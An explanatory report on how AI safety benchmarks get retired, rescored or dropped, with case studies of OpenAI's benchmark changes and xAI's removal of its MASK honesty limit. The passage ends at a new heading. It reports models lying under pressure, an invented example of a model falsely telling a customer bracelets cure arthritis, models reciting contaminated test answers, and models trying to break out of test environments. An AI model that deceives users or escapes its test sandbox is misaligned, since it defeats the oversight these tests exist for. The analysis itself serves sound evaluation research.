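# How the benchmarks used to call AI models safe get replaced, and what that does to the safety claims

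## What does it mean to call a model safe on the strength of a test?

Companies that build large AI models use test scores to support many of their public statements about how safe those models are. Most of the tests are benchmarks, which researchers use to compare models on a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. One benchmark may count how many computer-security exercises a model can solve, and another how often it refuses to help with a crime. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model's risk is acceptable, supported by evidence of this sort.

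The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that companies and governments partly rely on safety tests when they make highly consequential decisions about releasing models. But developers retire benchmarks, rewrite questions, move pass marks and sometimes stop running a test altogether, and the safety claim can keep exactly the same wording. Whether the claim still deserves the same trust depends on how the original score supported it.

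### From test items to a public claim

Suppose a company called Alder has built a model and worries that it could help an amateur break into corporate computer networks. Alder cannot measure that harm directly, because the break-ins have not happened yet and it cannot let the model attack real companies to find out. Instead it measures a proxy, something that stands in for the risk. Its engineers build 200 practice networks, hide a password in each, and give the model one try per network. An exercise counts as solved if the model returns the password. The model solves 58 of the 200, a score of 29%.

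That number depends on more than the model. Even if the exercises were a random sample of the networks Alder has in mind, which they probably are not, sampling error alone would leave a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 35%. The scoring rule can matter far more. Real attackers get more than one try, and if Alder allowed ten independent tries per network, the expected score would be somewhere between 29% and about 97%. It would stay at 29% if the model always solved the same 58 networks and never any other. It would rise to about 97% if every network were equally hard, because the model would fail all ten tries on a network with probability 0.71 to the tenth power, about 3%.

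Results on real benchmarks also depend on the set-up. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls the share of a benchmark's cases to which a model responds safely the "safety rate". The researchers tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. When they ran the models in a "map-reduce" arrangement, which splits a job into pieces and merges the answers, the safety rate on the same questions was between 1 and 38 percentage points lower, depending on the model.

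A score affects a model's release only once someone has set a threshold, which is the score or capability level at which the developer's own rules require a different decision. Before running the test, Alder wrote a rule that it would release any model solving 50% or more of the exercises only with extra safeguards, such as identity checks on users. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of such rules: if a measurable proxy for risk reaches a set level, a measurable proxy for the strength of the safeguards must reach another set level. The model solved 29% of the exercises, so Alder's rule requires no extra safeguards. Alder releases the model and publishes this sentence: "Our testing shows that this model poses a low risk of cyber misuse."

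Calling the model "low risk" goes well beyond reporting that it scored 29%. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive statements (the model achieved this score) from normative ones (the model is safe enough). "The model solved 58 of 200 exercises" is descriptive, and anyone with the exercises could check it. "Low risk" is normative, and it holds only if practice networks resemble real ones closely enough, a score of 50% lies safely below the point at which an amateur gets real help, customers will run the model much as Alder did, and the model's 29% was close to the best it could do.

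The last condition matters particularly because Alder used its exercises as a rule-out test, one on which developers take a low score to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A high score removes that reassurance but does not prove that the model is dangerous, since finding passwords in practice networks falls short of committing a crime. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026), an article on how test results turn into public statements, describes how OpenAI's policy handles this. OpenAI aims to approximate everything that a determined adversary could extract from the model, tests versions with almost no safety refusals where necessary, and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better techniques may draw out more later.

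### The documents that carry the claim

Alder would publish its reasoning in two places. The 50% rule would go in its safety framework, a standing policy on which risks it tests for, which results count as dangerous and what it will do in response. The 29% score and the sentence about low risk would go in the system card (some developers call it a model card), a report published with the model that covers its safety tests. A threshold constrains a developer more if it is set before the developer sees the score.

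The first safety framework appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" in a tracked category needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development.

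Few real thresholds are numerical like Alder's 50%. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. According to METR, only the frameworks of xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. When a threshold is described in words, a score alone can't establish that a model has crossed it, so somebody has to judge. At OpenAI, Samadi recounts, staff compile the results for an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the decision is based on the evidence as a whole as well as the scores.

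OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o shows how a single rating can hide differences between results. OpenAI rated the model "Medium" risk for persuasion, although the voice mode was low risk and the text mode only "marginally" crossed from low into medium. A reader who saw only the label would miss both details. OpenAI erred on the side of caution here by letting the higher result set the label, but the same kind of summary could just as easily hide a worrying result behind a reassuring label.

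Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a developer has kept to its framework. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The scores measure written commitments, not conduct, and a young field may reasonably score low against criteria from older ones. More important for judging safety claims, they found that vague wording often makes it hard to determine whether a company has honored a commitment.

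### Who judges the result

No general licensing body certifies frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and developers mostly judge their own. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) contrasts this with car safety, where US government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. The government office nearest to that role in AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its research. The White House finalized a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it is voluntary, and in September CBS News' *White House framework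 for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released it. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but developers set the thresholds themselves.

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing this late leaves little time to act on a bad result and misses whatever went wrong inside the company during development. In a newer approach, called embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) dates the first of these, by METR, to March 2026.

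In November 2026 OpenAI announced four more assessments, by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and has secured the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team and can choose which staff they speak to, and that it may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security or intellectual property. These assessments go well beyond examining the finished product, but they fall well short of an inspection whose terms OpenAI does not set.

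### Which direction of score is reassuring

Alder wanted a low score, but on other safety tests a developer wants a high one. A reader cannot interpret a score without knowing which kind of test produced it.

| Kind of test | What it measures | Reassuring result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Whether the model can do something harmful when testers push it to, such as breaking into a network | A low score |
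| Test of harmful tendencies | How often the model behaves badly when it could do otherwise, such as lying to its user | A low rate |
| Safeguard test | Whether refusals, filters and other protections stop misuse | High refusal of harmful requests, with few refusals of harmless ones |

A model may be able to deceive people skillfully but hardly ever do it. It should then score high on a test of its capability to deceive and low on a test of its tendency to deceive. A model can also have a dangerous capability and still do well on a test of its safeguards. A developer can release a model that knows a great deal about pathogens and argue that its filters keep the knowledge from the wrong people, but that claim is about the filters, and it fails if someone gets round them.

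A safeguard test needs to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful requests and be useless. Suppose Alder collects 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about resetting the password on one's own router. Its model refuses 470 of the harmful requests (94%) and 30 of the harmless ones (6%). Refusals can also distort a capability test, since a model that declines the exercises gets a low score whether or not it could do them, so testers may want a version with the refusals removed.

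The same questions can serve more than one purpose. DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISSI, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have good or bad uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports Scale's finding that models generally answered about 50% of the questions accurately and the best about 67%. Higher accuracy would be good for a chemist choosing an assistant but bad for somebody worried about poisons. Scale also found that models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous, which is a finding about their safeguards, whether or not the answers were correct.

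### Five forms of substitution

The developer usually chooses the test, sets the threshold and writes the claim, so it can also change any of them. In this report, "substitution" means a change that alters what supports a safety claim. It takes five forms: a change of test, items, scoring rule, threshold or status.

- A new test replaces the old one. Alder retires its 200 practice networks and tries its next model on 40 simulated companies.
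- The name stays and the items or the scoring change. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) released a corrected version of part of MSSBench, a benchmark of safety in particular situations, so "a score on MSSBench" can now refer to either version.
- The threshold moves. Alder's next model solves 55% of the exercises, and Alder raises the line for extra safeguards from 50% to 70%.
- A release condition, meaning a test result that a model must meet before the developer may release it, becomes a mere indicator. Alder had promised to hold back any model that lied in more than 10% of test conversations, and now it publishes the rate as one consideration among several.
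- The developer drops a test. OpenAI rated GPT-4o for persuasion under its framework, but the later Version 2, as METR lists its categories, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with no category for persuasion.

A change to a benchmark is probably easiest to overlook when the name stays the same. Anthropic, for example, reported a score of about 161 for its model Claude Mythos Preview on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index with the same name. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that Anthropic used a different selection of benchmarks and warned in its system card against comparing its scores directly with the public ones. Someone who sees the score quoted elsewhere may not see that warning.

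None of the five forms implies bad faith, and some changes plainly help. A developer may replace a test because it is saturated, meaning that models score so near the limit that it no longer tells them apart, or because it lacked construct validity, meaning that it did not measure what its makers said it measured. If Alder's 40 simulated companies resemble real targets more closely than the practice networks did, a low score on them is better evidence than the old 29%. But a low score is worse evidence if the companies are merely harder, so that even a dangerous model would fail. Alder could print "low risk of cyber misuse" on both system cards in either case, and readers could not tell from the wording which had happened. They would have to check whether the evidence for the claim is still as strong as before.

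## Why do developers replace safety tests?

Besides saturation, good reasons to retire a test include mistakes in the questions or scoring, answers that may have leaked into training data, and tasks that are too unlike real use. These problems bias scores in different directions, so how much of an old safety claim still holds after the test is replaced depends partly on what was wrong with the test.

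### Scores near the limit

Suppose Alder's next two models refuse 495 and 497 of its 500 harmful requests, or 99.0% and 99.4%. A gap of two requests could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, Alder would need roughly 8,000 requests for each model. The test is saturated, so the engineers can't use it to tell which of two good models is safer. They can still use it to check that both refuse nearly every request of this kind, and if a later model refused only 90%, they would know that something had gone wrong.

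Saturation is especially damaging to dangerous-capability tests. Alder called its first model low risk because it solved only 58 of 200 practice networks. If a later model solves 198, Alder can't make that argument. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* cites Lawrence Chan of METR, who says developers used to claim that a model could not do dangerous things and now must claim that it cannot do them while people watch it very closely. Alder would need either a harder test that the model fails or good evidence that its safeguards work.

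Tests can also stop separating models because every model scores zero. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download and modify, includes results from attacks on five simulated computer networks. No model completed any of the five attacks, even with hints. Such a test can't rank models, but on a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability, zero is the most reassuring score if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed.

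### OpenAI's move to Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's Standard tests for "disallowed content" measure how often a model avoids producing material that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful content or advice on committing crimes. In the system card for its o1 models, OpenAI (2024) reported that GPT-4o and o1 already did "close to perfectly" on these tests, and it added a harder set to measure further progress. Seven months later, in July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a set called Production Benchmarks. OpenAI said the Standard set had become "relatively saturated" and was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. It planned to stop publishing results on the Standard set soon.

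The new conversations resemble those people have with OpenAI's products and, unlike the old ones, include many rounds of question and answer. In both sets, another language model grades the answers, and the score is the share of answers that don't break OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI briefly published results on both sets. The table shows the scores for requests about crime, which OpenAI published in July for ChatGPT agent and in August for the other four models.

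| Model | Non-violent crime, Standard | Non-violent crime, Production | Violent crime, Standard | Violent crime, Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 100% | 82.6% | 100% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 69.2% | 100% | 81.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.3% | 65.6% | 100% | 74.4% |
| o4-mini | 99.1% | 65.8% | 100% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 57.3% | 100% | 63.3% |

All five models scored 100% on the old questions about violent crime. They scored between 63.3% and 93.3% on the new ones, which revealed differences between the models that the old set could not. Each row shows the same model's scores on both sets, so the lower scores on the new set don't mean that any model became less safe. Somebody who compared the 100% in an old system card with the 69.2% in a newer one could easily think that safety had declined.

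The scores are low partly because of how OpenAI chose the questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses", and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. On this hard set, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 79.0% for harassment, so it failed in 21% of cases. OpenAI also took a broadly representative sample of users' conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each, and used automatic labels to find violations. It estimated from these labels that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy. That is about 466 violations per million outputs, a rate some 450 times lower than on the hard set.

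The estimate for ordinary use is also imperfect, because traffic changes over time, OpenAI cannot reconstruct every context in which people use the model, and the automatic labels can be wrong. Averages over ordinary users are also a poor guide to what happens when someone deliberately seeks harmful help. But the second figure is still the better one for estimating how often a typical user will encounter a violation, while the first is probably better for comparing two models.

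Choosing questions because current models fail them can also exaggerate the next model's improvement. Suppose Alder's model gives a bad answer to 1% of requests, and Alder collects 500 of those failures into a new test. The model scores 0% because the test contains only questions it failed. A new model that also fails 1% of the time, but on unrelated requests, would score about 99% without being any safer. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect would usually be smaller. When OpenAI added mental health to its Production Benchmarks, the version of GPT-5 from August 15, 2025, scored 27.3%, and the version from October 3 scored 92.6%. Better training would produce a jump like that, and selection would produce part of it, but we can't work out from the two scores how much each contributed.

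Still, the harder set lets OpenAI detect when a model gets worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports statistically significant drops in scores compared with the previous Instant model, from 86.7% to 70.3% on gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% on sexual content. OpenAI says a separate safeguard stops graphic erotic content from reaching users. Whether or not that safeguard is enough, readers can ask about the declines, which might not have shown up on a test where every model scored 99%.

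### Faulty questions and faulty scoring

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, points out that scores can bunch together well below 100%. One possible cause is that some of the questions are broken.

SWE-bench Verified is a coding test made from real problems in open-source software. A model receives a description of a problem and the unrepaired code, and it passes if its repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by asking software engineers to review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500 of them. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI also used the benchmark as safety evidence. It was one of three tests listed in the assessment of AI self-improvement, the risk category that includes models taking over the work of AI researchers. OpenAI concluded that the gpt-oss models showed no improvement on the relevant tasks.

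By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

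Most of the flawed problems had hidden tests that checked for details missing from the description. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a model could repair the fault correctly and still fail because it chose a different name. Other tests checked for work outside the description. One problem came from a repair that fixed three faults, but its description covered only one while the tests covered all three.

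OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could fairly solve any of those 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had nearly reached it.

Tests that reject correct answers make a model look less capable than it is. This makes comparisons between coding assistants unfair, but it is more serious in a risk assessment, where underestimating a model's capabilities is falsely reassuring.

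OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI says flawed measurements can misrepresent safety cases, but it names no risk assessment that relied on SWE-Bench Pro.

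The figures of 80.3% and about 30% add up to more than 100%. If both are right, the best model must have passed some broken tasks, making up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these probably had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass, which makes a model look more capable than it is. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in that category, and the agents put 4.1% there. The balance between harsh and lenient tests therefore matters as much as the total number of broken ones, but the headline figure doesn't show it.

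Developers also have more reason to look for mistakes in a test when the result disappoints them. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified by starting from the problems that its model failed, which made it more likely to find tests that are too harsh than tests that are too lenient. Something similar happened with tests of whether a monitor can detect bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning. In a section of the GPT-5.4 Thinking card updated in April 2026, OpenAI reported substantial declines on two groups of these tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory. After reading samples, its researchers concluded that much of the decline probably came from mismatched grading, and OpenAI said it would drop both groups from future cards until it had fixed them.

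OpenAI may well be right, and it published the bad results along with its explanation. But if the scores had gone up, its researchers would have had less reason to read the samples, and the same grading faults could have gone unnoticed.

### Answers that leak into training data

Contamination occurs when a model was exposed to a test's questions or answers before being tested, usually because they were online when the developer collected its training data. OpenAI compares it to showing students the questions and solutions before an exam.

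SWE-bench Verified was very likely to end up in models' training data because its problems and solutions come from public code. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. One of these problems required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

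OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per problem, changing its approach as it went. All three could reproduce original solutions or specific wording from some of the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 recited a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem's description and repair after receiving only its identification number. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away.

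Contamination in a dangerous-capability test makes a model look more capable than it is, so the error is on the side of caution. A contaminated safeguard test instead makes the model look safer than it is, because a model that has trained on the exact attacks in the test may resist them but still fail against new ones. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card when reporting results on "prompt injection", an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Both test sets came from the same data as the training examples, so OpenAI warns that the results do not show how well the model handles new attacks.

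Models that can search the web may not need to remember the answers, because they can look them up during the test. To prevent this in some of its biology tests, OpenAI blocked certain websites, used a classifier to flag cheating, and had people review every flagged attempt.

Outsiders find contamination hard to rule out. Some methods need access to the training data, which developers rarely give, and others can miss reworded questions. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore argue that "no contamination detected" reflects the method used and does not prove that the training data were clean. Another way to check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether scores drop, as Scale AI did for a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Some models from the Phi and Mistral families did noticeably worse on the new set, while some of the leading models did about as well as before.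 Contamination can evidently inflate one model's score much more than another's, which distorts the ranking as well as the scores.

Developers can also write questions that have never been public. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down laboratory procedures they had used, and to change several steps if a procedure came from a publication. The scientists then described mistakes in carrying out the procedures, which the model has to find and fix. The test has 156 questions based on 52 procedures. An outside reviewer had recommended removing ProtocolQA, an older test that uses published procedures, from the assessment, but OpenAI kept it because it thought dropping it would leave a major gap. Keeping both tests seems sensible, since a large difference between a model's results on public and private procedures would be a warning sign.

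### Tasks unlike real use

OpenAI used to test resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, with StrongReject, which inserted a known jailbreak into a harmful request and checked the answer. But real attackers can try again after a refusal. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced this test with conversations in which the attacker probes the model, adapts and escalates. For mental health and self-harm, it now uses simulated users who adapt to the model's replies, and it grades every reply instead of only the last.

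More realistic tests can be harder to score reliably. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor on the new jailbreak test, and OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test. That caveat is fair for a new method, but it means the better-designed test will, for a while, give weaker evidence about whether the model has improved.

In cybersecurity, developers have long relied on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text. Alder's practice networks with their hidden passwords are tests of this kind. Such puzzles are usually short and have a known solution. By August 2025 OpenAI had stopped reporting results on the high-school-level ones because they were too easy to provide much information about risk. It was also using the simulated networks that no model could then break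 into. In one, the model had to exploit a weakness in an online shop, reuse stolen login details and move on through the network, working out the order of the steps itself.

This approach spread across the industry in 2026, as Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* described in July. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, had just released a benchmark that measures whether models can run their own code on somebody else's machine, gain higher privileges and reach a restricted network. Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard jailbreak benchmark that measures what a jailbreak leads to as well as whether one is possible.

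David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that Armadin's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. By late 2025 Armadin considered these benchmarks "useless". The company sells AI-driven security testing, so Slater has a commercial interest in dismissing the benchmarks, but his claim is consistent with OpenAI's decision to drop its easiest puzzles. Slater also thinks the field is very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Realistic tests also pose a practical problem, because models increasingly try to break out of the closed systems used to test them.

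In May 2026, OpenAI still used the old college-level and professional puzzles to test GPT-5.5 Instant, alongside its simulated networks and CVE-Bench, a test based on publicly known software flaws.

### How long safety tests last

Some tests have quickly stopped being useful. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warns that tests meant to be difficult for years now saturate in months. Transformer gives an early example from biology, LAB-Bench, released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about fixing laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts achieved with internet access. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after about 18 months and stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro after about five.

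The Production Benchmarks have held up better. OpenAI was still using them in August 2026, 13 months after it introduced them, though it had added categories such as emotional reliance and, in May 2026, merged "hate" with "harassment". Models may also be reaching the maximum score in some categories. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 100% on both extremism and non-violent crime, although GPT-5.5 Instant later scored 94.3% and 95.7% on them.

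A handful of cases like these can't establish how long benchmarks last on average, particularly since people are more likely to write about tests that fail quickly. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a pattern of "serial replacement", in which researchers release a harder benchmark once the leading models get similar scores on the old one. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was followed by MMLU-Pro for this reason. But they decline to estimate a half-life for benchmarks (the time it takes for half of them to need replacing), which would require an agreed definition of when a benchmark has stopped being useful, dated records of scores, and measures of uncertainty. They consider it an open question whether benchmarks are becoming obsolete faster than they used to.

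The best figures they cite come from a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 had high or very high saturation. Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. The study recorded whether each benchmark had saturated but not when, and it did not look at safety tests in particular.

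Developers can keep refreshing a test's questions instead of replacing the whole test every year or two. LiveBench, a general benchmark, draws new questions from recent material. Ulurmak and Kurban note that this makes scores from different dates hard to compare unless some questions stay the same. They add that keeping the questions private protects them from leaking but prevents outsiders from checking them, while publishing them afterwards allows checking but can shorten their useful life.

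## How did xAI's honesty test stop being a condition of release?

In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, made deployment conditional on a model lying on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK. By July 2026 it had changed the scoring, removed the limit from its safety framework and begun to call the result an indicator. Its newest model's published dishonesty rate was 0.67%, compared with 49% for a model released the previous November.

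### How MASK detects a lie

MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions that Richard Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to distinguish a model's lies from its mistakes. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the procedure. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying and records its answer. In a separate conversation, the tester finds out what the model believes, meaning what it answers consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The tester then compares the two.

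In an invented example, a hidden instruction tells the model that it works for a shop selling copper bracelets and must close the sale. A customer asks, "Do these cure arthritis?" and the model answers, "Yes, they do." In separate conversations with no shop or sale, the tester asks the same question several times, and the model always says no. MASK counts the answer to the customer as a lie because it contradicts the model's consistent belief. If the model had dodged the question by saying, "Many people enjoy wearing them," MASK would not count a lie. It also would not count one if the model's answers in the separate conversations had varied, because there would be no settled belief to contradict.

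The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. If Alder's model has consistent beliefs on 800 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts 360 of them, its dishonesty rate is 36%, although it lied on 45% of the questions where it could have lied. A limit of one in two is therefore looser than it sounds, because the model could lie on 499 of those 800 questions, or 62%, and still pass.

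### The limit and the scores

xAI first floated the number in February 2025. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, a lying rate below 50% was only an example of what a threshold might look like, alongside examples for tests of whether a model values power and whether it accepts correction. When xAI finished the document in August, MASK was the only one of these tests left with a limit. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) made a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" its criterion for accepting the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The idea was that a model prone to deceiving people would be harder to control.

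The table gives the sequence, with every rate as a percentage.

| Date | Framework or model | Limit or dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Draft framework | Example limit: below 50% |
| August 20, 2025 | Framework | Limit: below 1 in 2 |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% |
| August 26, 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| September 19, 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
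| November 17, 2025 | Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| December 30, 2025 | Framework | Limit: below 1 in 2 |
| April 7, 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27%, on "a modified version" of MASK |
| June 30, 2026 | Framework | No numerical limit, and no mention of MASK |
| July 14, 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67%, on MASK-Rectified |
| August 12, 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 1.90%, on MASK-Rectified (as corrected on August 17) |

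Grok 4.1 with reasoning only just passed, lying on 49% of 1,000 questions. Sampling error alone gives that rate a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 52%, so xAI couldn't be confident that the underlying rate was below the limit. xAI reported that honesty training had reduced how often Grok 4.1 lies, but it did not publish the rate before that training, and 49% was still six points higher than Grok 4's rate.

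### Two models above the limit

Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, scored 71.9% six days after xAI published the limit. In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI acknowledged that this was worse than Grok 4's score but did not mention the limit. It suggested that the result was partly due to its safety training, which teaches the model to answer every request that does not show clear intent to do something prohibited. A model trained this way would presumably answer a request to mislead a customer about bracelets.

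xAI argued that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. There is something to this. xAI ran MASK without the software that normally surrounds a coding model, and a programmer asking for a bug fix rarely puts the model under pressure to lie about arthritis. But in the same card, xAI noted that customers could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the usual tests. Having decided that general use was likely enough to test for, it then discounted the result because general use was unlikely.

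A coding model also has many opportunities to deceive its user, for example by claiming to have run a test it never ran. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that any analysis of loss of control should include coding agents. It also calls the 50% threshold "comically bad" and points out that xAI did not directly acknowledge breaking its own framework.

In its February draft, xAI had allowed that a release might be worthwhile despite a bad result on a particular benchmark, for instance if the model helped defenders more than attackers. xAI could reasonably have defended an exception on those grounds, but it would have had to say that it was making one.

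Grok 4 Fast followed in September. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives scores with and without an added instruction to answer truthfully and not to mislead the user, and the two sets of scores differ greatly.

| Set-up | No added honesty instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 47% | 21% |
| Reasoning off | 63% | 54% |

Without reasoning, the model's dishonesty rate was above the limit even when it was told to be honest. When reasoning was on, a few sentences telling it to be honest cut the rate by 26 percentage points without changing the model. xAI recommended that developers who particularly care about truthfulness turn reasoning on and add the instruction.

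xAI did not add the instruction itself. In its August framework, it had written that it uses the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to tell its models directly not to deceive users. The Grok 4 Fast card lists an honesty instruction among the measures xAI had put in place, but later acknowledges that the deployed system prompt contained no explicit instruction against deception. Anyone who relied on the framework would have expected the results in the right-hand column, but the deployed model's behavior was closer to the results in the left-hand column.

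### How the limit disappeared

xAI did not respond to these results by dropping the limit. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the August document on December 30, repeated the criterion word for word, along with a plan to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks.

xAI released Grok 4.20 under that framework in two modes, one of which has several copies of the model working together. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives an honesty score only for the single-agent mode. xAI explained that MASK replaces the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions that the multiple agents need. That is a sensible technical reason for not having a score, but without one, nobody could say whether the multi-agent mode met the release condition.

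The single-agent score of 27% came from a version of MASK that xAI had modified without saying how. xAI printed the score next to Grok 4's old 43% and concluded that the new model was "significantly more honest". It may have retested Grok 4 on the modified version, since it revised Grok 4's score on a virology test from 60% to 55% between the Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 cards. But Grok 4's honesty score did not change, and xAI did not say it had rerun any tests.

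xAI thought the improvement might come from better instruction-following. In the same card it blamed better instruction-following for a worse result, finding that Grok 4.20 was more easily led into misuse by system prompts that encouraged it. In that test the violation rate was 32%, against 16% for Grok 4. MASK also applies its pressure through the system prompt, so one might have expected a more obedient model to lie more often. Both explanations could be correct if the modified test included an instruction to be honest, but that is a guess.

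xAI dropped the MASK limit on June 30, 2026. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) mentions neither MASK nor any numerical limit. At the same time, xAI dropped a second limit, which required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

xAI still makes release conditional on a judgment that the risks are acceptable. It now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, a margin of safety, and a decision that takes account of how reliable the tests were. For loss of control, it uses an unnamed set of benchmarks, trials in closed environments and monitoring after release. This could well be stricter in practice than a rule that tolerated lying on 49% of questions. But outsiders could check the old rule by comparing two numbers, and they can't check the new one at all.

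Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) described the model's MASK-Rectified score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The published score of 0.67% would easily have met the old limit. Grok 4.5 also refused about 97% of dangerous questions on biology and chemistry, which would have met the other abandoned limit if the questions were comparable. So the published scores don't indicate that xAI had to drop the limits to release Grok 4.5, though the model's score under the old MASK rules is unknown.

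### When role-play counts as a lie

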